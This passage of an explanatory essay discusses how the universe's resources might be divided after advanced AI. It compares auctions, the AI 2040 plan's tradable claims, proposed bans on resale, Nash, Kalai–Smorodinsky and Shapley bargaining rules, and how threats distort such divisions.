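These prices also hold only if money invested today keeps pace with the world economy until the auction, through changes far bigger than the industrial revolution. Capital earns a return now because production requires it. If machines can build copies of themselves from raw materials, the owners of today's factories and data centres may have much less bargaining power. The essay *on owning galaxies* rejects the idea of trading AI company shares for moons and galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination about the future. *Dos Capital* raises the possibility that the winning bidders won't be human, because if AIs can own property,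 the best returns will go to AIs told to pursue them.

An auction with newly issued tokens avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't depend on anyone's old wealth having survived, but someone still has to enforce the results.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which humanity delays building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its ideas about dividing space are in an epilogue and a supplement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team took these ideas out of the main story because it worried that the subject would put off policymakers in Washington.

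In the epilogue, ordinary people receive claims to space resources and may sell them on a free market, including for assets on Earth. Since people who were rich before advanced AI own most of those assets, some of them buy up other people's galaxies. The old distribution of wealth therefore permanently affects who owns the universe. The epilogue accepts that this could create a permanent underclass, though its members would be rich by 2026 standards.

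The supplement considers some ways of softening this. One is a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The epilogue also describes setting aside 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically.

Dworkin's clamshells had no use outside the auction, so Ben would spend all of his on galaxies. In the *AI 2040* market he can keep one galaxy and trade the rest for a house by the sea, which may be a much better deal by his own values. Such trades also mean that somebody who already owns many houses can end up with many galaxies.

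### The case for a ban on sales

Critics of the plan replied that a society doesn't have to let people sell their claims. They would give everyone a share and prohibit transferring it by any route, including using it as security for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. The law already restricts some similar transfers. People can't sell their organs in most countries, Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits or most pension rights, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery.

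The critics think galaxies belong on this list because a very long life requires energy. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one, so a person who sells most of their share gives up years of life. The critics also point out that poverty still kills people in rich countries, through homelessness and untreated illness for example, and they expect it to kill in new ways in a much richer age, among people who are poor by that age's standards.

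The numbers make the argument about lifespans hard to assess. Over its lifetime, the Sun gives off enough energy to run a human body, at about 100 watts, for more than 10^34 years, if the energy could be stored. A galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars. Someone who values every extra year as much as the last would lose 99.9 per cent of what they could have had if they got one galaxy instead of a thousand. Ben would lose 10 points. Minds that think much faster than humans, or on a much larger scale, could use up the energy far sooner.

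A stronger argument for the ban is that very rich owners can pay for laws that favour them and use the proceeds to buy still more, even if everyone else starts out comfortable. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* takes a relaxed view of life under a few oligarchs, because at least one likely candidate, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. It suggests that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. Chloe would then have no wilderness, and although Ben might be delighted with a moon, his right to it would depend on people who had the means to change the rules.

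The critics' main historical example is Russia. In 1992 the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of Russian industry.

Resale was only one cause, however. Some of the biggest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government put up stakes in large oil and metals companies as security for bank loans and then failed to repay them. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped that scheme. Russians were also selling their vouchers during an economic collapse, when they needed cash and had little idea what the vouchers were worth.

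The owners might know just as little about what their galaxies are worth, but they wouldn't be so desperate. *Introducing Plan A* reports that in *AI 2040* everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035.

### Would many people sell?

One reply to the critics is that there would be so many claims that buyers would have little money to offer for each. People worth more than a million dollars now hold about $214 trillion in total. If they spent it all on everyone else's shares, they could offer an average of $26,000 for each share of 2.4 galaxies. A person with an income of $1.6 million would have little reason to accept. The rich would also be richer by then, so their offers would rise, but owners could afford to wait for a very good one. Many people might keep a share just because they liked the thought of owning it.

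If shares may be sold, how much a few buyers could acquire depends on how many people care about places they will never see. If half of humanity would sell a distant galaxy for the price of a good holiday, a few determined buyers could collect billions of galaxies without buying from anyone reluctant to sell.

A second reply is that a ban blocks trades both sides want. Suppose the designer gives Dan and Chloe 30 galaxies of each kind per person and then forbids all transfers. Each gets 90 points, when a swap would give each of them 120. The critics accept that a ban blocks some wanted trades, as the ban on selling oneself into slavery does, but they doubt that the resources would go to waste. An owner could at least have a galaxy mined and the output sent home, though only if the galaxy is close enough for a return trip.

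The two replies are hard to combine, because a ban on selling shares prevents much concentration only if it also blocks many trades that people want to make. Choosing between a ban and a free market on these grounds therefore requires some idea of how people would value distant galaxies after careful thought.

A designer could avoid much of the harm from a ban on sales by holding an equal-budget auction first. Dan would already have the near galaxies and Chloe the far ones, so they would lose nothing from the ban unless they changed their minds. The designer could then allow people to swap galaxies for other galaxies but not for anything on Earth. Ana could still exchange a nearby galaxy for several remote ones, and nobody could use an old fortune to buy out their neighbours. Ben would lose out, because he couldn't trade his second galaxy for his house by the sea.

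Any ban on selling shares would be hard to enforce. Ana could secretly pay Ben to run his galaxy exactly as she wished while he remained the official owner. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with legitimate trades. Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote some of his resources to producing pleasure, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl look much like computers doing something else. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out.

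To deal with this, Forethought would put a superintelligent guard on every ship that leaves the solar system. The guard would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a short list of universal rules, including respect for property, and any contracts people asked it to oversee. A ban on sales would need a more intrusive guard, because it would have to look for agreements that both parties wanted to hide.

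### Time to think, and a prize for altruists

Dworkin rejected what he called the starting-gate theory, that justice requires equality at the start and a free market afterwards. If the survivors farmed and traded freely after the auction, some would soon have more than others through talent or luck, and the envy test would fail. He would have taxed the lucky to compensate the unlucky, roughly as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand. But he thought people should live with the results of gambles they had knowingly taken.

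A person who sells a galaxy in the first week is gambling, perhaps unknowingly, because the buyer may have far better advice and the seller may want something quite different after a century of thought. A waiting period would help by giving people a little of the reflection that extrapolated volition assumes, and a delay of ten or even a hundred years matters very little when the journey takes billions. The designer would also have to forbid promises to sell later, or buyers could sign people up on the first day.

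Releasing the resources in stages protects people even if they ignore good advice. Someone who sells their whole first allotment, about a quarter of a galaxy, still has nine to come. But if each release comes ten times later than the one before, the tenth takes place in ten billion years, long after ships for the farthest galaxies would have to leave. Releasing everything over a few thousand years would lose very little and still give many generations time to learn from the first sales.

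The prize for altruists has a different purpose, which is to let people get ahead by behaving well. The AI Futures Project worries that if people expect a division to follow bargaining power, they will spend the years before it competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risks. Critics doubt that the prize would work, because people who fear permanent poverty would rather accumulate assets than behave well and hope for a prize.

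They also expect people to fake it. If one person in a thousand qualified, ten per cent of the reachable universe would give each of them about 240 galaxies, a hundred times an equal share. For that much, plenty of people would learn exactly what the judges were looking for. The judges could consider only what people did before the prize was announced, which would make faking much harder, but then the prize couldn't encourage anyone to behave better.

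## Bargaining rules and the fallback they assume

An equal split or an auction needs someone with the authority to impose it. Without that authority, people would have to agree on a division, and they would compare every offer with what they expected to get if talks failed. The economic theory of such agreements began as an account of what two sensible people would settle for, but several of its formulas also serve as proposals for what would be fair.

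A bargaining problem consists of all the agreements the parties could reach and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one of the agreements.

The theory gives each outcome a number for each person, which economists call its utility, based on the gambles the person would accept. If Ben would be equally happy with a quarter of the universe for certain or a coin toss between all of it and nothing, the quarter's utility for him is halfway between the utilities of nothing and the whole. Like the points in the earlier examples, these utilities can't be used to tell whether Ben cares about galaxies more than Ana does, because doubling all of his, or adding ten to each, would describe exactly the same choices.

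### Multiplying the gains

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash imagined two rational people who bargain equally well, know each other's preferences, and can agree to a lottery between outcomes. Real negotiators are rarely so evenly matched or well informed, but an AI that had worked out both people's extrapolated volitions could bargain for them under those conditions.

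Nash listed the conditions that an agreement between two people should meet. It should be efficient, meaning that no other agreement is better for both of them. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Rescaling one person's utilities should not change which agreement they reach. And if they would pick an agreement from a list, they should still pick it when other options are removed. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

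Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains:

(Ana's utility − her fallback) × (Ben's utility − his fallback)

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains and rescales both people's utilities so that each gains 1 from it. No available agreement can then give them gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an agreement into the first one would produce a product above 1. If they could have any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, their positions would be identical, so they would take 1 each. The real list of agreements is shorter but still includes that one, so they should pick it from the real list too.

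Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that efficiency follows from the other conditions and the weaker requirement that both people do better than their fallback.

### An equal fraction of the best

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition people most often dispute. Suppose Ana and Dan are dividing the universe, and both have linear value. Nash's rule gives them half each. Now suppose half the galaxies are too remote for Dan to use. Nash's rule still gives them half each, so Dan gets every galaxy he can use, while Ana gets only half of those she can use. She might reasonably expect him to give up some of the nearer galaxies.

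Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. First work out the most that each person could gain from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than the fallback. Then choose the best agreement that gives both people the same fraction of that maximum:

(Ana's gain ÷ her largest possible gain) = (Ben's gain ÷ his largest possible gain)

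In the example with Dan, Ana would get two-thirds of the universe and Dan one-third, and each would have two-thirds of the most they could get.

Rachmilevitch writes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that the two rules share every condition except one, with Kalai and Smorodinsky using monotonicity in place of Nash's independence. Monotonicity requires that if new agreements become possible, and Ben could now have at least as much as before at every level of Ana's utility, he does not end up with less.

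Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose the best compromise gives Ana and Ben 75 points each out of 100, and then an invention allows an outcome where Ana has 100 and Ben has 70. The invention also widens the choice of lotteries, so whatever Ana gets, Ben could have at least as much as before. Nash's rule picks the new outcome, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and Ben loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would use a lottery to give each of them about 77.

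### One division, four answers

Utilitarians would choose the outcome with the largest sum of everyone's utilities. To apply that rule, someone has to decide how much of Ben's utility is as good as one unit of Ana's. Neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs this comparison, though the second does compare how close each person gets to their own best outcome.

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the whole universe. Ana's utility equals her share, x. Ben's utility is the square root of his share, √y. Ben wants more here than he did before, when one galaxy brought him to 90 points, but his value is still satiable. A quarter of the universe gives him half the utility he would get from all of it. Both get nothing if they don't agree.

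| Rule | Ana's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 67% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal division | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The sum rule gives Ben a quarter of the universe, because beyond that each extra sliver would add less to his utility than it takes from Ana's. Nash's rule maximizes x√(1 − x), so Ana's share x is two-thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets their utilities equal, because each could have had at most 1. So x = √(1 − x), which makes x about 0.618.

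The sum rule's answer depends heavily on the units. Doubling the weight on Ben's utility would give him the entire universe, while halving it would give him about 6 per cent. Neither change would affect the other two rules' answers. For two people with linear value, the sum rule is even more erratic, because it gives everything to whoever has the higher utility per galaxy, however small the difference.

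Equal division avoids measuring utility altogether, but it ignores the differences in taste that an auction can use.

### Why Ben gets less

Suppose that Ana and Ben have provisionally agreed on half each, and each considers holding out for 51 per cent. Ana would accept almost a 2 per cent risk that the talks collapse and leave her with nothing. Ben would accept only about a 1 per cent risk, because half gives him 71 per cent of the utility he would get from everything. Ana can therefore push harder. Nash's rule gives her two-thirds, the share at which both would accept the same risk for the same small gain.

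Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that under Nash's rule, caution about gambles that could end in a breakdown, or an outcome nearly as bad, weakens a bargainer, while caution about gambles between good outcomes makes no difference. So Ben is in a weaker position because a small share is already so much better for him than none, not because he would hardly notice a tenth galaxy. Rausser and Simon also show that someone can be more cautious than another person about almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer, as long as they are bolder about the worst ones.

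Caution can also help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982) point out in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that if an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement, a cautious person needs better terms before they will sign. Suppose Ben is cautious and is sure of a quarter of the universe if talks fail, while any agreement has a one-in-five chance of leaving him with nothing. He would want at least 39 per cent to sign, while someone who values shares linearly would sign for 31 per cent.

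Whether Nash's rule is unfair to Ben depends partly on why his utility grows so slowly. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that it is strange for attitudes to risk to affect an agreement that involves no risk. In the standard theory, one curve describes both how much a person wants more and how much they dislike gambling. The curve can therefore be the same for a Ben who has run out of things to do with galaxies and a Ben who would happily use them all but hates to gamble. The second Ben has a much better complaint. Volij and Winter tried a theory of choice that separates the two attitudes and found that a cautious person who becomes more cautious still gets exactly the same share.

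Even the first Ben can object that he gets a sixth of the universe less than he would under an equal split, and receives nothing in return. Ana's larger share can't be justified by saying she does more good with the galaxies, because Nash's rule does not depend on that. Volij and Winter give the example of two people dividing 50 poker chips. If each chip becomes worth twice as much money to one of them, the division stays the same. Ana gets more because she is more willing to risk ending up with nothing. That may explain why Ben would accept a smaller share, but it hardly shows that he should.

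The size of the loss matters too. Suppose Ben has the smaller appetite from the earlier example and is dividing ten galaxies with Ana. An equal split would give him 99.999 points. Nash's rule gives him 1.3 galaxies and 95 points, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him one galaxy and 90 points. Few people would object to Ben losing about 5 or 10 points if Ana got almost twice as much as she would from an equal split.

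### From two people to eight billion

Nash's rule extends to any number of people by multiplying everyone's gains together. Suppose half of humanity is like Ana and the other half is like the Ben whose utility is proportional to the square root of his share. If everyone's fallback is nothing, each Ana gets 3.2 galaxies and each Ben gets 1.6, the same two-to-one ratio as when there were only two people.

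The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule seemed more favorable to Ben, but it leaves him very little when billions of people are bargaining. It would give everyone the same fraction of the utility they would get from owning the whole universe. Each Ana gets about 4.8 galaxies, roughly one part in four billion of her best outcome. Ben reaches the same fraction of his with between 58 and 5,800 stars. Owning everything is a reasonable benchmark for two negotiators, but it makes little sense for billions.

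The division under the sum rule depends on the scale used to measure how much people value their shares. If owning the whole universe counts as 1 for everybody, the Bens get everything, because small shares are worth much more to them on that scale. If one galaxy counts as 1 for everybody, each Ben gets a quarter of a galaxy and the Anas get the rest. The gambles people would accept can't show which scale is right.

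### What happens if the talks fail

So far, everyone's fallback has been to get nothing. This is simple, but someone would have to keep people away from the galaxies after the talks failed. It also favors some values over others, though it seems impartial. If nobody gets any galaxies, they all stay wild, which is exactly what Chloe wants, so she could get her way by refusing every proposal.

Another possible fallback is the status quo. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and each keeps what he has if they can't agree. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. This fallback is natural for things that people already own, but nobody owns the galaxies. If the talks failed, the present situation wouldn't last, because some people would start building ships and seizing what they could.

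The most realistic fallback may be a fight. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they won't accept a compromise worth less to them than 80 per cent of total victory, and the welfarists won't accept one worth less to them than 20 per cent of their own victory.

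Both can do better than that by compromising, because each side can give up what it cares about least. The welfarists might get rid of suffering insects and leave the large animals that the ecologists love. Tomasik finds that Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, assuming a particular curve for the possible compromises. Both sides gain, but the stronger one keeps its advantage. Tomasik thinks compromises unavoidably follow power in this way, even though most people believe everyone deserves an equal say.

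A designer who wanted the uncertainty of a fight without the damage could make the fallback a lottery in which one person, picked at random, decides everything. If Ana and Ben each had an even chance, Ana wouldn't accept less than half of the universe, or Ben less than a quarter. Nash's rule would then give Ana about 63 per cent, so Ben would get slightly more than when the fallback was nothing. If the fallback were instead a fight that destroyed half of the universe, Ana's share would fall to 60 per cent. The destruction would worsen Ben's fallback less than Ana's, because losing half the prize reduces its utility to him by less than half.

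The lottery is much worse for Ben when everyone takes part. A one-in-8.3-billion chance of owning everything is worth as much as a certain 2.4 galaxies to Ana, but only about 15 to 1,500 stars to Ben. If humanity is again half Anas and half Bens, the Anas' fallbacks are together worth half of the universe and the Bens' are worth almost nothing. Nash's rule divides only the other half, so each Ana ends up with 4 galaxies and each Ben with 0.8.

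Some people might refuse any compromise and insist on the lottery. Tomasik gives the example of someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. He expects such people to be rare.

An equal share for everyone is the fallback that protects Ben best. When he and Ana are dividing a single resource, she can't offer him anything for his half, so they stay at 50 per cent each. People who want different things can still trade, and Nash's rule would divide the near and far galaxies between Dan and Chloe just as the equal-budget auction did. But the designer would need enough power to hand out the equal shares if the talks failed, and someone with that much power could have imposed a division without any talks.

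### Splitting the surplus

When two people both have linear value and want the same galaxies, Nash's rule reduces to a simple formula:

Ana's share = her fallback + ½ × (total − her fallback − Dan's fallback)

The amount in brackets is the surplus, which is what they would lose by failing to agree. Nash likewise found that bargainers who can pay each other in money should make equal profits. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer in this case.

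Suppose Ana and Dan are dividing ten galaxies. Without an agreement, she could get four and he could get two. They split the surplus of four equally, so Ana ends up with six and Dan with four.

Under this formula, the division can also be more equal when fighting would be more destructive. If Ana would win a fight for the universe 80 per cent of the time and fighting did no damage, the fallbacks would add up to the whole universe and she would get 80 per cent. If fighting destroyed half of everything, her fallback would be 40 per cent and Dan's 10. They would split the other half evenly, leaving her with 65 per cent and him with 35.

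In the ten-galaxy example, Ana gets seven galaxies instead of six if she raises her own fallback from four to six. She also gets seven if she lowers Dan's from two to zero, so she can benefit from threatening him even though lowering his fallback does her no direct good.

### When the parties are moral theories

The same problem arises for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's rule to this case, treating the moral theories as the parties and weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is to be true. If the person has 75 per cent confidence in one theory and 25 per cent in another, the rule raises the first theory's gain to the power of 0.75 and the second's to the power of 0.25, then multiplies the results.

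When people negotiate, there is a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point produces sensible results. They consider giving each theory the worst outcome available to it, or holding a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals the decision-maker's confidence in it. They also consider doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality didn't matter. None of these seems uniquely compelling to them.

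One of their examples shows how a bad choice of fallback could distort the result. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He can fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, or the eradication of a disease that harms people and some animals. Under a theory that counts all sentient creatures, these options score 10, 20 and 15. Under a theory that counts only humans, they score 10, 0 and 9. Suppose Abdullah is equally confident in the two theories, and each theory's fallback is its worst available score, which is 10 for the first and 0 for the second. Nash's rule then chooses the disease programme, with gains of 5 and 9 over the fallbacks.

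Then a fourth application arrives, for research that would inject rats with random chemicals. It scores −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the first theory's fallback to −50. Cash transfers now have gains of 60 and 10, and their product, 600, beats the disease programme's 585. The money therefore goes to cash transfers because of a proposal that both theories reject. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would prevent this by ignoring such proposals when they set the fallback. The same precaution would make sense when dividing the universe. If Eve's fallback were the worst outcome anyone could bring about, she would be in a terrible bargaining position even if nobody meant to bring it about.

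A poor fallback can even lead Nash's rule to select the best option according to a theory that the person considers very unlikely. Suppose someone has 99 per cent confidence in one theory and 1 per cent in another, and each theory's best option scores 1 by that theory and 0 by the other. If the fallback scores −200 by the likely theory but only −0.5 by the unlikely one, Nash's rule selects the unlikely theory's best option. This happens despite the likely theory's greater weight, because the fallback is so much worse by that theory.

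The result also depends on whether the parties bargain over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious weakness, because nobody can put every decision of a lifetime into one negotiation. If Dan and Chloe's fallback were nothing and they bargained over the near galaxies first and the far ones later, Nash's rule would split each kind evenly, and they would miss the gains from sorting.

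Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer another approach to moral uncertainty, which adds up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by confidence in that theory. Like the sum rule, this approach needs a common scale, which the theories may not share.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a newer version of the bargaining approach. They start from the idea that someone with 30 per cent confidence in a theory should use 30 per cent of their resources as that theory recommends. But dividing resources this way can be wasteful. In their example, a donor split equally between two theories would give half the money to help people have more children and half to contraception, and the two gifts would cancel out. Malaria nets would be better than nothing on both theories, so the donor should give all the money to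 those instead. People with equal shares of the universe could waste their resources in the same way if they could not bargain.

### Paying people for what they add

Another family of rules bases each person's share on what they contribute. The best known is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If people joined a project one at a time, and each newcomer received whatever their arrival added to the total, a person's Shapley value would be the average of what they received over all possible orders of joining.

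Suppose a factory owner and a worker can produce 100 together and nothing apart. Whoever arrives second adds 100, so averaging over the two orders of arrival gives each of them 50. With two people, this is the same as giving each their fallback plus half of the surplus.

Now suppose AI runs the factory and the owner can produce 100 alone. The worker adds nothing in either order, so the owner gets 100 and the worker gets zero. One of the conditions that define the Shapley value is that anyone who never adds anything gets nothing. If AI makes human labour worthless and a few companies own the machines that can settle other galaxies, a contribution rule could leave almost everyone else with no share.

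Defenders of such rules say that bargainers have no reason to include people who have nothing to offer. They also doubt there is a principled way to be more generous. If people can get a share without contributing anything, someone could demand one for a pet rock, an imaginary friend, or each of the 37 trillion cells in their body.

A designer can exclude rocks without asking what they contribute, because rocks have no values for a share to serve. Deciding who has a claim comes before choosing a bargaining formula, and a worker is still a person after a machine takes over their job.

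What people contribute also depends on what they own. Suppose one company can build ships, and there are nine galaxies, each worth 10 once settlers reach it. If the company can take the galaxies freely, its Shapley value is 90. If nine other people own one galaxy each, the ships and the galaxies are worth nothing without each other, so each owner gets 5 and the company gets 45. Contribution therefore can't settle who should own the galaxies to begin with.

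The Shapley value can also reward people for not committing sabotage. Suppose the unemployed worker could cut the owner's output from 100 to 60 if they failed to reach a deal. Cooperation would then add 40, and the worker's Shapley value would rise from zero to 20.

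## How threats change the division

In the last example, the worker who could wreck the factory's output got 20 for leaving it alone. Bargaining rules that start from a fallback create the same incentive to make someone else's fallback worse. A threat is a conditional commitment to take an action one would not otherwise take, chosen because it harms the other party.

### Choosing the fallback

Nash's original rule takes the fallback as given, but his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) lets the parties choose it. Each party first picks a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail, and tells the other. Each then separately demands an amount. If both demands can be met, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, both parties carry out their threats.

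Many pairs of demands would be stable in this game, because neither party gains by asking for more than the other has left them. Nash argued that the parties would settle on the division given by his earlier rule, applied from the fallback their threats create. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave this step a stronger justification by working out a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. Each party knows how the demands will come out, so they pick the threat that leads to the best division for them.

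When Ana and Dan split the surplus equally, Dan gains half a galaxy for every galaxy's worth his threat would take from Ana's fallback, and loses half a galaxy for every galaxy's worth it would take from his own. Other theorists have proposed different ways of handling threats, but Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that all the major ones give the same division when two people know each other's options and can pay each other.

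### An act that never happens

Suppose Ana and Dan are dividing 100 nearby galaxies, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. They would normally take 50 each. But Ana also has settlements elsewhere that she values as much as 40 galaxies. Dan finds a way to ruin them that would leave him worse off by the equivalent of 5 galaxies, and he commits to doing so if the talks fail.

Ana's fallback is now −40 and Dan's is −5. An agreement would give them 100 galaxies and save them 45 in losses, so the surplus is 145 and each gains 72.5 over their fallback. Ana ends up with 32.5 galaxies and Dan with 67.5. The threat has moved 17.5 galaxies from her to him, even though nobody touches her settlements.

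If Ana could threaten Dan in the same way, they would return to 50 each, but each would now lose 45 if negotiations broke down. Threats can also waste resources even if nobody carries them out. Ana would give up as many as 17.5 galaxies to make her settlements safe, and Dan would give up as many for the means to ruin them.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that such rules reward people for inventing new harms. If Dan could, at no cost to himself, do something to Ana that she would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule would give him $500 for not doing it, and more if he invented something crueller.

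A threatened person can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which two players would get 3 points each by pursuing their own interests. One player can threaten to do something that would lower their own score by 1 point and the other player's by 6. If bargaining starts from that threat, Nash's rule gives the threatener 4.75 points and the victim only 2.5. Without the threat, it would have given them 4 each.

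### Who has the advantage

Threats work better for people who would lose little by carrying them out. If Dan lost 30 galaxies by wrecking Ana's settlements, instead of 5, the threat would bring him only 5 extra galaxies. If he lost 40, it would bring him nothing. So a person who has built very little, or who can hide from the consequences, can more easily threaten a war that would frighten someone with a thousand settled worlds.

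Threats also favour people who are willing to do what others abhor. If Ana and Dan are dividing 100 galaxies, Ana's share is (100 + Dan's loss − Ana's loss) / 2, where the losses are what each would suffer, measured in galaxies, if Dan carried out his threat. If Dan would lose 5, Ana gets nothing once her loss reaches 105. It would take little to bring Eve to that point, since she might consider one moon full of suffering minds worse than losing every galaxy she could have had.

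Dan doesn't have to be cruel already to make a credible threat. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill warns that groups could alter their own motives, or bind themselves, so that they really would create things other groups consider bad. Eve can't easily make similar threats, because she most wants to prevent the cruelty that would frighten other people. Forethought similarly argues that people who hold the correct moral view, whatever it is, may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

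### The trumpeter and the pianist

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite defended a division that reflected this kind of advantage. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live in flats with a thin wall between them and can play only during the same hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, but Matthew would rather both play than neither.

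Braithwaite's method for sharing the evenings gave Matthew 27 for every 16 that Luke got. Matthew did better because he could threaten to play every night, which would hurt Luke more than it hurt him.

John Rawls objected in *Justice as Fairness* (1958) that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he added that people accept principles of justice so that force and cunning will not settle their disputes. Matthew's tolerance for noise would probably help him in a quarrel with Luke, but it doesn't give him a better claim to the evenings. Similarly, being able to ruin Ana's settlements using few resources doesn't make Dan deserve 17.5 more galaxies.

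One reply is that people may not keep to a rule that ignores power. The economist James Buchanan argued in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that a settlement has to reflect roughly what people could get without one, because otherwise those who could do better by fighting will eventually break it. Dan has a reason to renegotiate if a designer gives him 50 galaxies when a threat could get him 67.5.

But a division based on threats has a similar weakness. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier imagined slave-owners who free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving. The owners save the cost of whips and guards, and the slaves escape the whipping. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep their promise. Ana would likewise have no reason to keep to her 32.5 galaxies once her settlements were safe. So neither division will last unless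 something maintains it. If the designer can remove the means of carrying out threats, an equal division may last. If not, Buchanan has the stronger case.

### When threats fail

In Nash's model, well-informed parties always reach an agreement, so nobody carries out a threat. In practice, Dan might misjudge whether Ana will give in, or Ana might think he is bluffing. They might also make incompatible commitments before either learns about the other's.

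Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, argues that even a few such failures could cancel much of what groups with different values gain by trading, because harms may count for much more than benefits. Some people think suffering matters more than happiness. Others think there is a limit to how good the future can be but none to how bad it can get. Terrible things may also take far fewer resources to create than equally wonderful ones.

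Suppose trade would raise a group from 50 per cent of its ideal future to 90 per cent. If people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent that way does 40 times as much harm as a unit could do good, the harm cancels the whole gain. The result can be worse on views that total good and bad separately, with an upper limit on each, before combining them. A very large future might reach both limits, which would make it worth nothing overall if the limits are equal and less than nothing if the limit on the bad is higher.

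Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires sacrifices. If people succeeded, trade could bring most kinds of value close to their ideal, with linear values the main exception. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how often people would carry out threats. They also say that they haven't looked into the subject in depth, and that others hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely. Their argument is therefore a good reason to worry about threats, but it gives little indication of how likely disaster is.

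### Leaving harm out of the fallback

The most direct defence is to calculate the fallback as if nobody could harm anybody else. Gauthier proposed a similar rule, that people may not bargain with anything they gained by making others worse off than those others would have been without them. Dan's fallback is then zero, and so is Ana's, because her settlements would be safe if he weren't there. They each take 50 galaxies.

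Diffractor suggests a version that doesn't need a list of forbidden acts, because the fallback can include only what each party would want to do if the talks failed. With no deal left to win, Dan would lose 5 galaxies by ruining Ana's settlements and gain nothing, so he wouldn't do it and the fallback excludes it. To allow for more outcomes, the parties could also follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, as long as neither would want to ignore it.

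There may be many such fallbacks, though, and some are better for Ana than others. A bigger problem is that this test depends on what people want, which they can change. If Dan trains himself to enjoy wrecking settlements, he would wreck them after failed talks, so the wrecking becomes part of the fallback. A commenter on Diffractor's post raised this objection. Another suggested basing the fallback on what actually happens when negotiations break down, but when people reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened without one.

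Treutlein shows that even without threats, two people who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, for every agreement that gives each person at least what they would get by acting alone, some smaller group could do better by leaving.

### Refusing to give in

Ana could instead commit never to give in to threats. If Dan knows this, he has no reason to threaten her, because he could only lose galaxies by doing so.

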